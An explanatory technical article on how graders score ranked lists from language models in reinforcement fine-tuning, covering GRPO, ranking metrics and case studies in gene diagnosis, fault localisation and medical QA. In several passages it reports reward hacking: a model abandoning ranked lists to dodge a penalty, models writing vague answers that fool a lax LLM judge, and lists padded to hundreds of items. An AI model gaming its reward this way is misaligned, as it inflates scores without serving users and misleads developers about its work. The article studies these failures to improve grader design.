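# Grading ranked predictions against ground truth: multi-factor rewards and how models exploit them

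## How a ranked list becomes a training signal

Some questions have one correct answer but many plausible ones, such as which gene causes a patient's disease, which service brought down a website, or which document contains a given fact. A developer can ask a language model to answer such a question with a ranked list of candidates, the most likely first. If the correct answer (the *ground truth*) is already known, a program called a *grader* can find its position in the list (its *rank*, counted from 1) and convert that into a number. Graders often add together several components, such as a score for the rank, a deduction for repeated or invented entries, a score for the reasoning that led to the list, and a score for correct formatting.

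The grader's score can be used to measure how good the model is. It can also serve as a *reward*, which a training algorithm uses to change the model so that its outputs earn higher scores. Further training of this kind is called reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT). A flaw in the grader does more damage when the score is used as a reward, because training makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, whether or not they deserve their scores.

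### OpenAI's gene-ranking demonstration

A well-known example comes from OpenAI's December 2024 video presenting the method, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The task was to name the gene behind a rare genetic disease. Justin Reese, a computational biologist at Berkeley Lab, and his collaborators had drawn the data from hundreds of published case reports, and about 1,100 cases were used for training. Each case listed the patient's symptoms, along with symptoms that were absent, which help rule out genes. The prompt was to list all the genes that might be responsible, sorted by likelihood, with an explanation. The data file also contained the causal gene, which was visible to the grader but not to the model.

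A list scored 1 if the right gene was in first place and 0.7 if it was in second. (The automatic captions give the second score as "7", but the presenters had just described a scale from zero to one.) The score fell gradually to zero from there, but the presenters gave no values for third place or below.

The company trained o1-mini, a small model, in this way and compared it with the larger o1 on about 200 cases. Before training, o1-mini ranked the right gene first in about 17% of cases. After training, it did so in 31%, compared with 25% for o1. No causal gene appeared in both the training and validation data, so the model could not have improved by memorising which symptoms go with which gene. The improvement over the untrained o1-mini is about 28 cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over o1 is about 12 cases, which could be.

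### The loop, step by step

The developer guide OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes the procedure as a cycle of sampling, grading and updating. For ranked lists it runs as follows.

1. The training program takes one case from the data and gives the model the prompt, without the answer.
2. The model writes several complete outputs for that same prompt. Each one is a *rollout*: some reasoning, then a list. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the lists differ.
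3. The grader extracts the list from each rollout, compares it with the ground truth and returns a number.
4. The training algorithm works out which rollouts did better than the others.
5. It adjusts the model's weights so that the better rollouts become more probable and the worse ones less probable. Then the next case follows.

The model being trained is a *policy*, a rule for producing outputs, and training shifts it towards outputs that score well. It never sees an ideal list, whereas in supervised fine-tuning a model learns to reproduce example answers. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, but open-source libraries run the same kind of training loop.

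Step 4 needs a precise rule. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from a merely easy case. GRPO does without that network and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. For rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ on the same prompt, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

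$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts on one gene case, graded with the scores from OpenAI's demonstration. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.367.

| Rollout | Rank of the correct gene | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.09 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | +0.27 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7 | +0.27 |
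| 4 | not in the list | 0.0 | −1.63 |

The two lists with the gene in second place have a positive advantage only because of the fourth rollout. If it had also put the gene second, the rewards would be 1.0, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the advantages would be +1.73 for the first rollout and −0.58 for each of the others. The same list with the same reward of 0.7 would then become less probable, because GRPO scores each reward relative to the others in its group. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so rewards within a hundredth of one another can produce advantages as large as those from rewards that are far apart. A minor component of a grader can therefore determine the update when the major components are tied.

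The advantage then enters the quantity that training maximises. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the main term is

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. When the advantage is positive, the term grows as the token becomes more probable, but the clip removes any incentive to raise $\rho$ above $1+\varepsilon$ in one update. When the advantage is negative, the term grows as the token becomes less probable, and the clip limits the incentive to lower $\rho$ in the same way. A further penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model.

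When GRPO grades only the finished output, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. Rewarding a list that has the right gene first and three absurd genes after it therefore also reinforces the absurd genes and any reasoning that came before the list. Only comparison with other rollouts, over many cases, can separate the parts that earned the reward from the parts that didn't. OpenAI advises developers to make tasks hard to guess partly because a lucky guess reinforces the bad reasoning behind it.

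If all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every numerator in the formula is zero and the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula in *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator. Some training recipes discard such groups, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Dr. GRPO, one of the other variants surveyed in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), drops the division by the standard deviation because that division introduces a bias. All of these variants still need rewards that differ within a group. According to OpenAI's guide, a model that always fails at a task, or always gets full marks, will gain nothing from RFT.

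### Why ask for a list

Reese remarked in the video that a ranked list is useful even when the correct gene is not at the top, because a researcher can look through the other possibilities. A single wrong answer would give the researcher no other genes to check.

Partial credit also lets the policy learn from hard cases, where no rollout puts the right gene first. Suppose two of four rollouts put it second and two omit it. A grader that rewards only first place returns four zeros, so the advantages are all zero and the case provides no training signal. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the policy moves towards lists that contain the right gene.

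It is less clear how much partial credit helps in practice. The blog post *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models* describes a small test from a personal project on a related gene task, with about 600 training examples. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained once with a reward of 1 divided by the rank, and once with a reward of 1 for first place and 0 otherwise. On roughly 270 test cases, the two versions put the right gene first about equally often. The version trained with partial credit did better further down the list, and significantly so from the top five onwards. This is a modest result from a single pair of runs, but it fits the difference between the rewards, since only the first gives credit for a right answer below first place.

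### Locating failures in software

A second task has a much more elaborate grader. *ThinkFL* (Zhang, Zhai et al., 2026) trained small language models to find the faulty component in a microservice system, an application made of hundreds or thousands of small programs that call one another. When a user's request fails or becomes very slow, a separate detector flags it, and the model starts from the record of that request. The model can call a trace tool, which returns the further calls that a given step triggered, and a metrics tool, which returns any of a component's measurements (such as processor load) that deviated strongly from their usual values around the time of the failure. After each result, the model decides which tool to use next. It finally outputs a ranked list of suspected components with explanations, and its path of tool calls stays on record. Engineers then check the answer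 and, if the first suspect is wrong, use the list and the path as leads to find the true cause themselves. The confirmed cause becomes the ground truth, and the grader scores the list's ranking, the path and any invented or repeated suspects.

Zhang and colleagues also train with GRPO, but they describe it as giving each rollout a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta r_i)$ and raising the log-probability of every rollout according to its weight. With $\beta = 1$, the four rewards in the table above would give weights of 0.35, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.13. Taken literally, this would reinforce even the list without the right answer, though less than the others. Their first experiments used an existing library, OpenRLHF, so their code may well have followed the standard formula.

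An invented outage shows how such a grader behaves when the model is uncertain. Exactly one of five components is at fault, and the available evidence supports these probabilities:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the true cause | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The ground truth for any single outage is one component, not a set of probabilities. C is the cause in 15% of such outages, and a rollout that ranked C first then gets full marks, even though A was the better bet. Over many similar outages the luck averages out, and training favours the list with the highest expected reward, though only roughly, since GRPO does not weight all cases equally. Under the demonstration's scores for the first two places, the list "A, B" has an expected reward of 0.50 × 1.0 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.64, compared with 0.55 for "B, A" and 0.50 for "A" alone. This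 grader therefore rewards putting the more likely cause first. Adding B to "A" also raises the expected reward by 0.14, although the model knows no more about the outage. That increase is reasonable here, since an engineer would want to hear about B.

### Reward hacking and failure to learn

A reward stands in for something else, such as engineers finding the fault sooner, and the two can come apart. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal criterion. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$. A proxy reward is *hackable* with respect to the true reward if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

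$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though it is worth half as much to the owner. They prove that if every possible randomised policy counts, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every grader is therefore hackable in principle, and the important question is which loopholes the model finds during training.

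Other definitions describe when reward hacking occurs, rather than when it is possible. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says it occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the policy it started from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says it occurs when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs that maximise the proxy but degrade the true objective. Both definitions require harm, which is a little too strict for ranked lists, because a grader has also failed if scores rise while predictions get no better. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that direct training on the reward reliably raised the visible score, while the hidden measure of safety failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Reward hacking here therefore means raising the reward in a way that does not serve, or harms, the purpose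 the reward stands for.

In the gene project in *Recreating OpenAI’s reinforcement fine-tuning demo with Llama models*, the reward for a smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model included a penalty for unnecessary text in the list of genes. The model soon avoided the penalty by producing a single gene name instead of a ranked list.

Failing to learn is different from reward hacking. If a policy in the outage example stays with the order "B, A", its average reward stays at 0.55, which correctly reflects the poor list. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical symptom of reward hacking as a reward that rises while the real metrics do not. When Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on a ranking metric, the average reward fell and the responses became shorter. They called this a clear symptom of reward hacking, but by the textbook's test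 they misapplied the term, because a policy that loses reward is not exploiting the grader. Something in the training went wrong, and fixing it requires a better learning signal rather than closing a loophole, as one would for hacking.

Overfitting can also look like hacking, because the training reward rises while the model gets no better on new cases. When a model overfits, its reward on a validation set stays flat. Hacking usually raises the validation reward too, because the same grader scores those cases and the same tricks work on them. Detecting hacking therefore requires a measure that doesn't share the grader's loophole, or a person who reads the lists.

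## Scoring the position of the correct answer

The central component of a ranked-list grader converts the rank of the correct answer into a score. Most formulas for this come from information retrieval, the field that studies search engines. When there is exactly one correct answer, the best order of candidates is the same under these formulas, but they differ in how much the score drops as the correct answer moves down the list.

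### Hit@k and reciprocal rank

The simplest score, *hit@k*, is 1 if the correct answer is among the first $k$ items and 0 otherwise. Its average over many cases is the share in which the correct answer reached the top $k$, which Zhang and colleagues call Recall@k. Hit@k ignores the order within the top $k$, so hit@5 is 1 whether the correct answer is first or fifth. Hit@1 avoids this problem but gives no credit for a near miss.

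*Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so second place earns 0.5 and third place 0.33. Its average over many cases is called the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Zhang and colleagues treat a missing answer as having infinite rank, which makes its reciprocal rank 0.

Under these definitions, MRR can never be lower than Recall@1, so readers can compare the two to check published results. A correct answer in first place scores 1 on both hit@1 and reciprocal rank, and one anywhere else scores 0 on hit@1 and at least 0 on reciprocal rank. Yet for one dataset, Zhang and colleagues report a Recall@1 of 69.51% and an MRR of 59.32% after the second of ThinkFL's three training stages.

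Recall figures also set an upper limit on MRR. On a second software system, ThinkFL ranked the correct component first in 61.23% of cases, in the top two in 71.30%, the top three in 73.26%, the top five in 81.25% and the top ten in 87.67%. Even if every correct component held the best rank these figures allow, MRR would be 71.1%, but the paper reports 76.32%. The two rival methods in the same comparison also exceed their limits. Either some of these numbers are wrong or they come from different cases or definitions, so small differences between the paper's results deserve little weight.

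### Discounted cumulative gain

A search engine usually has many relevant documents to find, some more useful than others. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Indicators of IR Performance*, designed a score for this situation. An assessor gives each document a relevance grade, for example from 0 to 3. The score adds up the grades from the top of the list, but divides each grade by the logarithm of its rank, because users are less likely to look at documents further down. If $G[i]$ is the grade of the document at rank $i$, the *discounted cumulative gain* (DCG) is

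$$\text{DCG}[1] = G[1], \qquad \text{DCG}[i] = \text{DCG}[i-1] + \frac{G[i]}{\log_b i} \quad \text{for } i > 1$$

For discounted cumulative gain, Järvelin and Kekäläinen chose to divide each document's grade by the logarithm of its rank. They thought dividing by the rank itself, as reciprocal rank does, would reduce the grades too steeply for users who keep reading. With base $b = 2$, a document at rank 1,024 still counts for a tenth of its grade.

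Their example list has the grades 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0. The first two count in full, since $\log_2 2 = 1$. The third adds $3/\log_2 3 = 1.89$, and the total after ten documents is 9.61. The best possible order of all the relevant documents in their example would give 11.83. The *normalised* DCG, or nDCG, is therefore 9.61/11.83 = 0.81.

A different version is now common. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning to Rank*, train a language model to recommend products and use nDCG as the reward. For a list of $K$ items in which the item at rank $k$ has grade $g_k$, their formula is

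$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2^{g_k} - 1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

The exponent makes a grade of 3 worth 7 and a grade of 2 worth 3, so the most relevant documents count for more. Adding 1 to the rank makes the discount begin at second place. The example list above has an nDCG of 0.85 under this formula, so nDCG figures are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

With a single correct answer of grade 1, the best possible total is 1, and the common version of nDCG reduces to $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$. The original version becomes $1/\log_2(\text{rank})$ from second place on, which gives first and second place the same score of 1. A policy trained on it would gain no reward by moving the correct answer from second place to first. A larger base makes this worse. In base 10, the logarithm of 2 is 0.30, so the printed formula would multiply the grade of a document in second place by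 more than three.

### Weighted cutoffs and linear scores

A grader can also combine several hit@k scores. Li, Belligundu and colleagues (2026), in *RRCM*, train a model to predict the next book, film or CD that a person will choose. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward is

$$0.5\,\text{hit@1} + 0.3\,\text{hit@5} + 0.1\,\text{hit@10} + 0.08\,\text{hit@50} + 0.02\,\text{hit@100}$$

(The paper's settings list the cutoff 10 twice, but its method section gives these five cutoffs, which match the five weights.) An answer in first place meets all five cutoffs and earns 1, while one in second to fifth place misses only the first and earns 0.5.

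The distant cutoffs make sense because a reward that stopped at ten would usually be zero. Even after training, the right book was in the top ten in only 3.6% of test cases. The model writes only one title, and a separate program fills the list with the catalogue titles closest in meaning to it. Partial credit therefore rewards writing a title that resembles the right one, not having the right book as a second or third guess.

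Linear scoring subtracts the same amount for each place. Zhang and colleagues use it in one part of their grader, the recall grader, because they considered reciprocal rank too sparse a signal for training. A correct answer in first place scores 1, and the score falls by 0.1 with each further place, reaching 0 in eleventh place. The table compares all these scores for a single correct answer.

| Rank | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG, original | nDCG, common | RRCM | ThinkFL, linear |
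|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.356 | 0.333 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.315 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
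| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.301 | 0.289 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.289 | 0.279 | 0.10 | 0.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.279 | 0.270 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| missing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not specified |

OpenAI's gene demonstration gives second place a score of 0.7, which is between the common nDCG and the linear score. The last two entries in the ThinkFL column are odd and are discussed later in this section.

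### Why the best order is the same

Let $s_i$ be the score for having the correct answer at rank $i$, and suppose that $s_i$ falls with every place. Take a list in which a candidate with probability $p$ of being correct stands directly above one with a higher probability $q$. Swapping the two changes the expected score by

$$(q\,s_i + p\,s_{i+1}) - (p\,s_i + q\,s_{i+1}) = (q - p)(s_i - s_{i+1})$$

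Both factors are positive, so the swap always raises the expected score. Any list that isn't in order of probability contains such a pair, and repeated swaps end with the candidates sorted from most to least probable. That order therefore has the highest expected score, whatever the exact values of $s_i$.

If some places share a score, the sorted list is still one of the best, but other lists may tie with it. For example, reordering the first five items doesn't change Hit@5, and reordering the items in places two to five doesn't change the RRCM reward.

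Like RRCM's score, any score that never increases as the correct answer moves down the list is a weighted sum of hit@k scores. The weight on hit@k is $s_k - s_{k+1}$, where $s_k$ is the score for placing the correct answer at rank k. Reciprocal rank gives successive cutoffs weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, while the linear score gives each of the first ten a weight of 0.1. Choosing a position formula therefore means deciding how much each cutoff matters.

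### How much lower places are worth

The five-component outage shows the effect of that choice. Components A to E have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so the sorted list has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.50 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.333 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.685. The table gives the list's other expected scores and those of two worse lists.

| List | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Reciprocal rank | nDCG, original | nDCG, common | RRCM | Linear |
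|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.685 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.535 | 0.866 | 0.653 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| A, E, D, C, B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.636 | 0.774 | 0.724 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The same list can score anywhere from 0.50 to 1.00 depending on the formula, so a score of 0.90 means little unless the formula is known. Which mistake lowers the score more also depends on the formula. Under reciprocal rank, swapping A and B lowers the score by 0.150, while reversing the four candidates below A lowers it by only 0.049. Under the linear score, the swap lowers it by 0.03 and the reversal by 0.05. Reciprocal rank suits a user who will probably act on the first suggestion. The linear score suits an engineer who checks the suspects one by one with the same effort each time, since it depends only on the average number of checks, which is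 2.0 for the sorted list.

The size of these gaps matters less in GRPO than it appears from the table, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it in any group with only two different rewards. If two rollouts rank the answer first and two rank it second, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the score is reciprocal rank, the common nDCG or linear.

The choice of formula starts to matter when a group contains at least three different outcomes. Suppose three rollouts rank the answer first, second and fifth, and a fourth omits it and earns 0. The list with the answer second then has an advantage of +0.20 under reciprocal rank, +0.35 under the common nDCG and +0.71 under the linear score. Reciprocal rank mostly reinforces the list with the answer first. The linear score reinforces the first two lists almost equally and mainly discourages leaving the answer out.

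### When several answers are correct

The best order depends on the formula when a case can have more than one correct answer. Suppose, in a different system, A and B fail together in 60% of outages, and C fails alone in the other 40%. Reciprocal rank conventionally uses only the first correct answer in the list, while the common form of DCG adds a score for every correct answer.

| List | Expected reciprocal rank | Expected DCG | Expected nDCG |
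|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.733 | **1.179** | 0.800 |
| A, C, B | **0.800** | 1.152 | 0.804 |
| C, A, B | 0.700 | 1.079 | **0.816** |

Each score has a different best list, marked in bold. DCG is highest when the list is sorted by probability, as before. For reciprocal rank, putting B second, after A, adds nothing, because B is correct only when A is. For nDCG, the best possible total is 1.631 when A and B have failed but only 1 when C has, so finding C is worth more than finding either A or B. A developer whose cases can have several causes therefore has to decide whether users need one cause quickly or all of them.

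### The recall grader in ThinkFL

The full formula for Zhang and colleagues' recall grader is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{r}{r_{\max}} & \text{if } r \le r_{\max} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{r_{\max}} & \text{if } r > r_{\max} \end{cases}$$

$r$ is the position of the true cause counted from 0, so $r = 0$ is first place, and $r_{\max}$ is 10. At $r = 10$, which is eleventh place, the first line gives 0. At $r = 11$, the second line gives 0.1. A list would therefore earn more with the true cause in twelfth place than in eleventh. This reverses the swap argument for those two places, where the less likely of two candidates should come first.

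This follows from the formula as printed. Zhang and colleagues do not report that any model exploited it, and their code may differ. The "≤" could also be a misprint for "<". In that case, the first line would end at $r = 9$ with a score of 0.1, the second line would continue at 0.1, and the score would never rise.

How the grader treats a missing answer is probably more important. The paper describes no separate rule for this case. If the grader uses an infinite rank, as the paper does for MRR, a missing answer earns 0.1, the same as tenth place and more than eleventh. A group in which some rollouts rank the true cause tenth and the others omit it would then provide no training signal, and adding an eleventh candidate could only lower the expected score. If a missing answer earns 0 instead, ranking the true cause eleventh earns no more than omitting it, while ranking it tenth or anywhere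 below eleventh earns 0.1.

The paper's test results suggest how often each problem could arise. On the dataset where the trained model most often missed the top ten, the true cause was in the top five in 73.56% of cases and in the top ten in 74.92%. Few answers ranked sixth to tenth, so eleventh and twelfth place were probably rare too. The cause was not in the top ten in about a quarter of cases on this dataset, and in 8% to 24% of cases on the other five. A developer could remove both problems by using $\max(0,\, 1 - r/10)$ for listed answers and 0 for missing ones.

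### What position leaves out

All these scores treat every wrong candidate ranked above the answer as equally bad. Zhang and colleagues describe a failure in which three running copies of the same currency service all had abnormal measurements. ThinkFL could not tell which copy was at fault and usually named the wrong one. An engineer sent to the wrong copy is still looking at the right service, unlike one sent to an unrelated service. If the true cause is ranked second, both mistakes get the same score.

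Position scores also leave out the time it takes to check each candidate. Suppose that in the outage example, A takes 30 minutes to check and B takes 5. If A comes first, an engineer finds A after 30 minutes or B after 35. If B comes first, the engineer finds B after 5 minutes or A after 35. Either way, checks on the other three components start after 35 minutes. Putting B first saves 3.5 minutes on average, even though A is more than twice as likely to be the cause. No position score in this section would reward that order over the one sorted by probability.

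Some failures also do more harm than others when the model misses them. Multiplying all rewards for severe outages by ten would have practically no effect under standard GRPO, because all rollouts in a group answer the same case and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. To give severe outages more weight, a developer could include them more often in the training data, or keep the multiplier and use a variant such as Dr. GRPO that omits the division. Neither change would help with a rare but dangerous cause when the evidence points to another one. If E were such a cause, with its probability of 0.05, the sorted list would still put it last.

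## What happens when a ranking metric is used as the reward

Researchers usually measure a ranking model with a metric such as MRR, so the obvious reward is the metric itself. Published attempts have had very different results. In one, the reward fell during training. In others, a similar reward improved the rankings or led the model to produce lists with hundreds of entries.

### ThinkFL's failed first attempt

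Before designing their multi-part grader, Zhang and colleagues tried reciprocal rank as the only reward. They first fine-tuned two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a small set of diagnostic conversations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, which taught them to call the trace and metrics tools. They then trained both models with GRPO. The smaller model's average reward stayed at about 0.38, while the larger model's reward and response length both fell steadily. The trained models tended to name a culprit after a single step. When they took several steps, the steps were often shallow or repetitive, and many tool calls were valid in form but irrelevant to the failure.

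Zhang and colleagues blame the shape of the reward, which they call "non-smooth and discontinuous". They argue that the reward falls so steeply from one rank to the next that most sampled outputs receive almost none, which leaves the algorithm little to learn from.

The discontinuity can't be the cause. A rank is a whole number, so every rank score moves in jumps, including the linear score that they adopted instead. GRPO doesn't need a smooth reward anyway. If a policy with weights $\theta$ produces output $o$ with probability $\pi_\theta(o)$, its expected reward is

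$$J(\theta) = \sum_o \pi_\theta(o)\, r(o)$$

A small change in the weights changes the probabilities slightly, so $J$ changes smoothly even though $r$ has jumps.

The claim about near-zero rewards is more serious, but it is hard to reconcile with an average reward of 0.38. If more than half of the smaller model's outputs earned almost nothing, the rest must have averaged over 0.76, so most of those ranked the right component first. Nearly all rewards would then be 1 or 0, and in a group with only two different rewards, the linear score gives the same advantages as reciprocal rank. If the average instead came from many second and third places, most outputs did earn something. Either way, the steepness of reciprocal rank does not deprive GRPO of a signal.

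A lack of variety in the model's outputs would remove the training signal. A model that always solves 38% of the cases and always fails the rest would still average 0.38, but every group would be tied, so no formula could produce an advantage. The repetitive outputs make this plausible for the 3-billion-parameter model. Counting the tied groups would show whether it happened, but the paper doesn't report this count.

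The larger model's falling reward needs a different explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to prefer short, "low-risk" responses. But reciprocal rank doesn't penalise long investigations or wrong guesses, so short responses are no safer. If long chains of tool calls did fail more often, switching to short ones would have raised the average reward. Instead it fell steadily, which suggests a problem in the optimisation, such as updates that were too large, or a change in the data, such as harder cases later in the run.

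The update rule is another possible cause. If the code followed the printed formula, which reinforces even the worst rollout in a group, each update would mostly have reinforced whatever the model happened to write. That can narrow a model's behaviour without improving it. But the update rule can't be the only cause, because the later, successful training stages also used GRPO.

Those later stages also count against another of the paper's explanations, that small models lack the capacity to recover from sparse rewards. After the full three-stage training, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an average MRR of 59.4% over six test sets, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 62.9%. (The paper calls the larger model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in others.)

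Like the failed experiment, the first of the three stages consisted of a short round of imitation followed by reinforcement learning with a rank score. After this stage, the smaller model had an average MRR of 48.5%. Unlike the failed experiment, the stage used the linear score, added a score for well-formed tool calls and sampled more varied outputs, so the change of formula may have contributed little. The linear score also didn't prevent a setback in the second stage, where the average recall score rose from 0.35 to 0.55, fell all the way back, and then climbed to about 0.75 within the next 100 steps.

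### Three rewards for medical answers

Reciprocal rank worked much better in a medical experiment. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer medical questions with a list of possible answers, the most likely first. They made 14,382 training questions by having a language model rewrite multiple-choice exam questions as open ones. Their main starting model was Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, about the size of ThinkFL's larger Llama. They also used GRPO, with eight rollouts per question, but the model had no tools and went straight from reasoning to a list.

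They compared three rewards. The accuracy reward ignores order and pays in full if any item contains the text of the correct answer:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the correct answer appears anywhere in the list} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The MRR reward divides this by the rank $r$ of the first correct item, so $R_{\text{MRR}} = R_{\text{acc}}/r$. The third reward, Judge-MRR, is also 1 divided by the rank, but it uses another language model (the *judge*, here GPT-4.1 mini) to decide which item is correct, so a correct answer can be worded differently from the ground truth. Each reward was combined in equal parts with a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

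The table shows the results, averaged over four medical benchmarks. Accuracy is the percentage of lists that contain the correct answer at any position. The first two score columns rely on the judge, and the next two require an exact match, ignoring capitalisation.

| Reward | Accuracy, judge | MRR, judge | Accuracy, exact | MRR, exact | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.96 | 33.07 | 10.38 | 8.81 | 2.39 |
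| Accuracy | 56.61 | 40.26 | **22.11** | **16.17** | 5.94 |
| MRR | **61.60** | 44.89 | 20.96 | 15.83 | 16.97 |
| Judge-MRR | 60.90 | **48.68** | 14.86 | 12.16 | 4.46 |

All three rewards improved the rankings, though comparing them with the first row overstates the gains. When the prompt asked the untrained model to reason first, as the training prompts did, it reached an accuracy of 48.5% and an MRR of 38.5% according to the judge. It also tended to repeat itself, and its lists averaged 186 items. Compared with this baseline, the MRR reward raised MRR by about 6 points and the accuracy reward raised it by fewer than 2.

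The models rank differently in the exact-match columns. The model trained on accuracy has a slightly higher MRR than the one trained on MRR, even though the accuracy reward does not depend on position. The model trained on judge-MRR comes last of the three, probably because string matching trains a model to use the exam's wording, while a judge also accepts synonyms.

Judge-MRR also has an advantage in the first two columns, because the same judge with the same instructions graded both the training and the test. Taveekitworachai and colleagues repeated the training with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and kept GPT-4.1 mini for the test. The MRR was still 48.0%, so the lead doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge model. The judge's instructions do matter, because they list many ways of gaming the judge and tell it to reject them. When the training judge had much shorter instructions, the model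 learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted. Its training reward went up, but its test MRR was only 26.2% when graded by the judge with the full instructions and 3.9% by exact match.

### How much is chance

Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained the same starting model on the plain MRR reward twice, so their results can be used to estimate how much runs vary. The second run, reported in an appendix, was part of a later experiment on penalising long lists and had the penalty set to zero. According to the judge, the main run reached 61.60% accuracy and 44.89% MRR, with 17.0 items per list. The second run reached 54.95% accuracy and 41.59% MRR, with 4.7 items per list.

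Unless the two MRR runs differed in a way the paper doesn't mention, chance alone can move accuracy by almost 7 points and more than triple the average list length. The accuracy reward's 56.61% lies between the accuracies of the two MRR runs, so the main table doesn't show that either reward leads to more correct answers. The MRR reward beats the accuracy reward in judged MRR by 4.6 points in one run but only 1.3 in the other. Judge-MRR's lead is safer, at 3.8 points over one MRR run and 7.1 over the other.

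The long lists in the main MRR run also seem to come from a few extreme outputs. Its answers averaged 319 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,154. Both figures would result if about 2% of the answers reached the 8,192-token limit and the rest had about 150 tokens. A typical list would then have about five items, as in the second run.

### Lists with hundreds of items

Taveekitworachai and colleagues write that the MRR reward encourages longer lists, but the formulas suggest that the accuracy reward should do so more strongly. Neither reward deducts anything for an extra item. Adding a candidate at place $k$ with probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected accuracy by $p$ and the expected reciprocal rank by only $p/k$. In the outage example, adding component E in fifth place would raise the expected accuracy by 0.05 and the expected reciprocal rank by 0.01.

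Runs from other starting models mostly agree with the formulas. The table shows the judge's accuracy and MRR, and the average list length.

| Starting model | Accuracy reward: accuracy | MRR | Items | MRR reward: accuracy | MRR | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6 | 40.3 | 6 | 61.6 | 44.9 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no request to reason | 67.1 | 37.1 | 615 | 63.0 | 41.2 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.8 | 34.7 | 808 | 58.4 | 34.9 | 735 |
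| Qwen3 4B | 71.6 | 40.6 | 801 | 58.6 | 40.3 | 6 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 57.0 | 31.9 | 831 | 59.4 | 35.0 | 814 |
| m1 7B | 66.3 | 37.1 | 773 | 67.3 | 42.1 | 719 |
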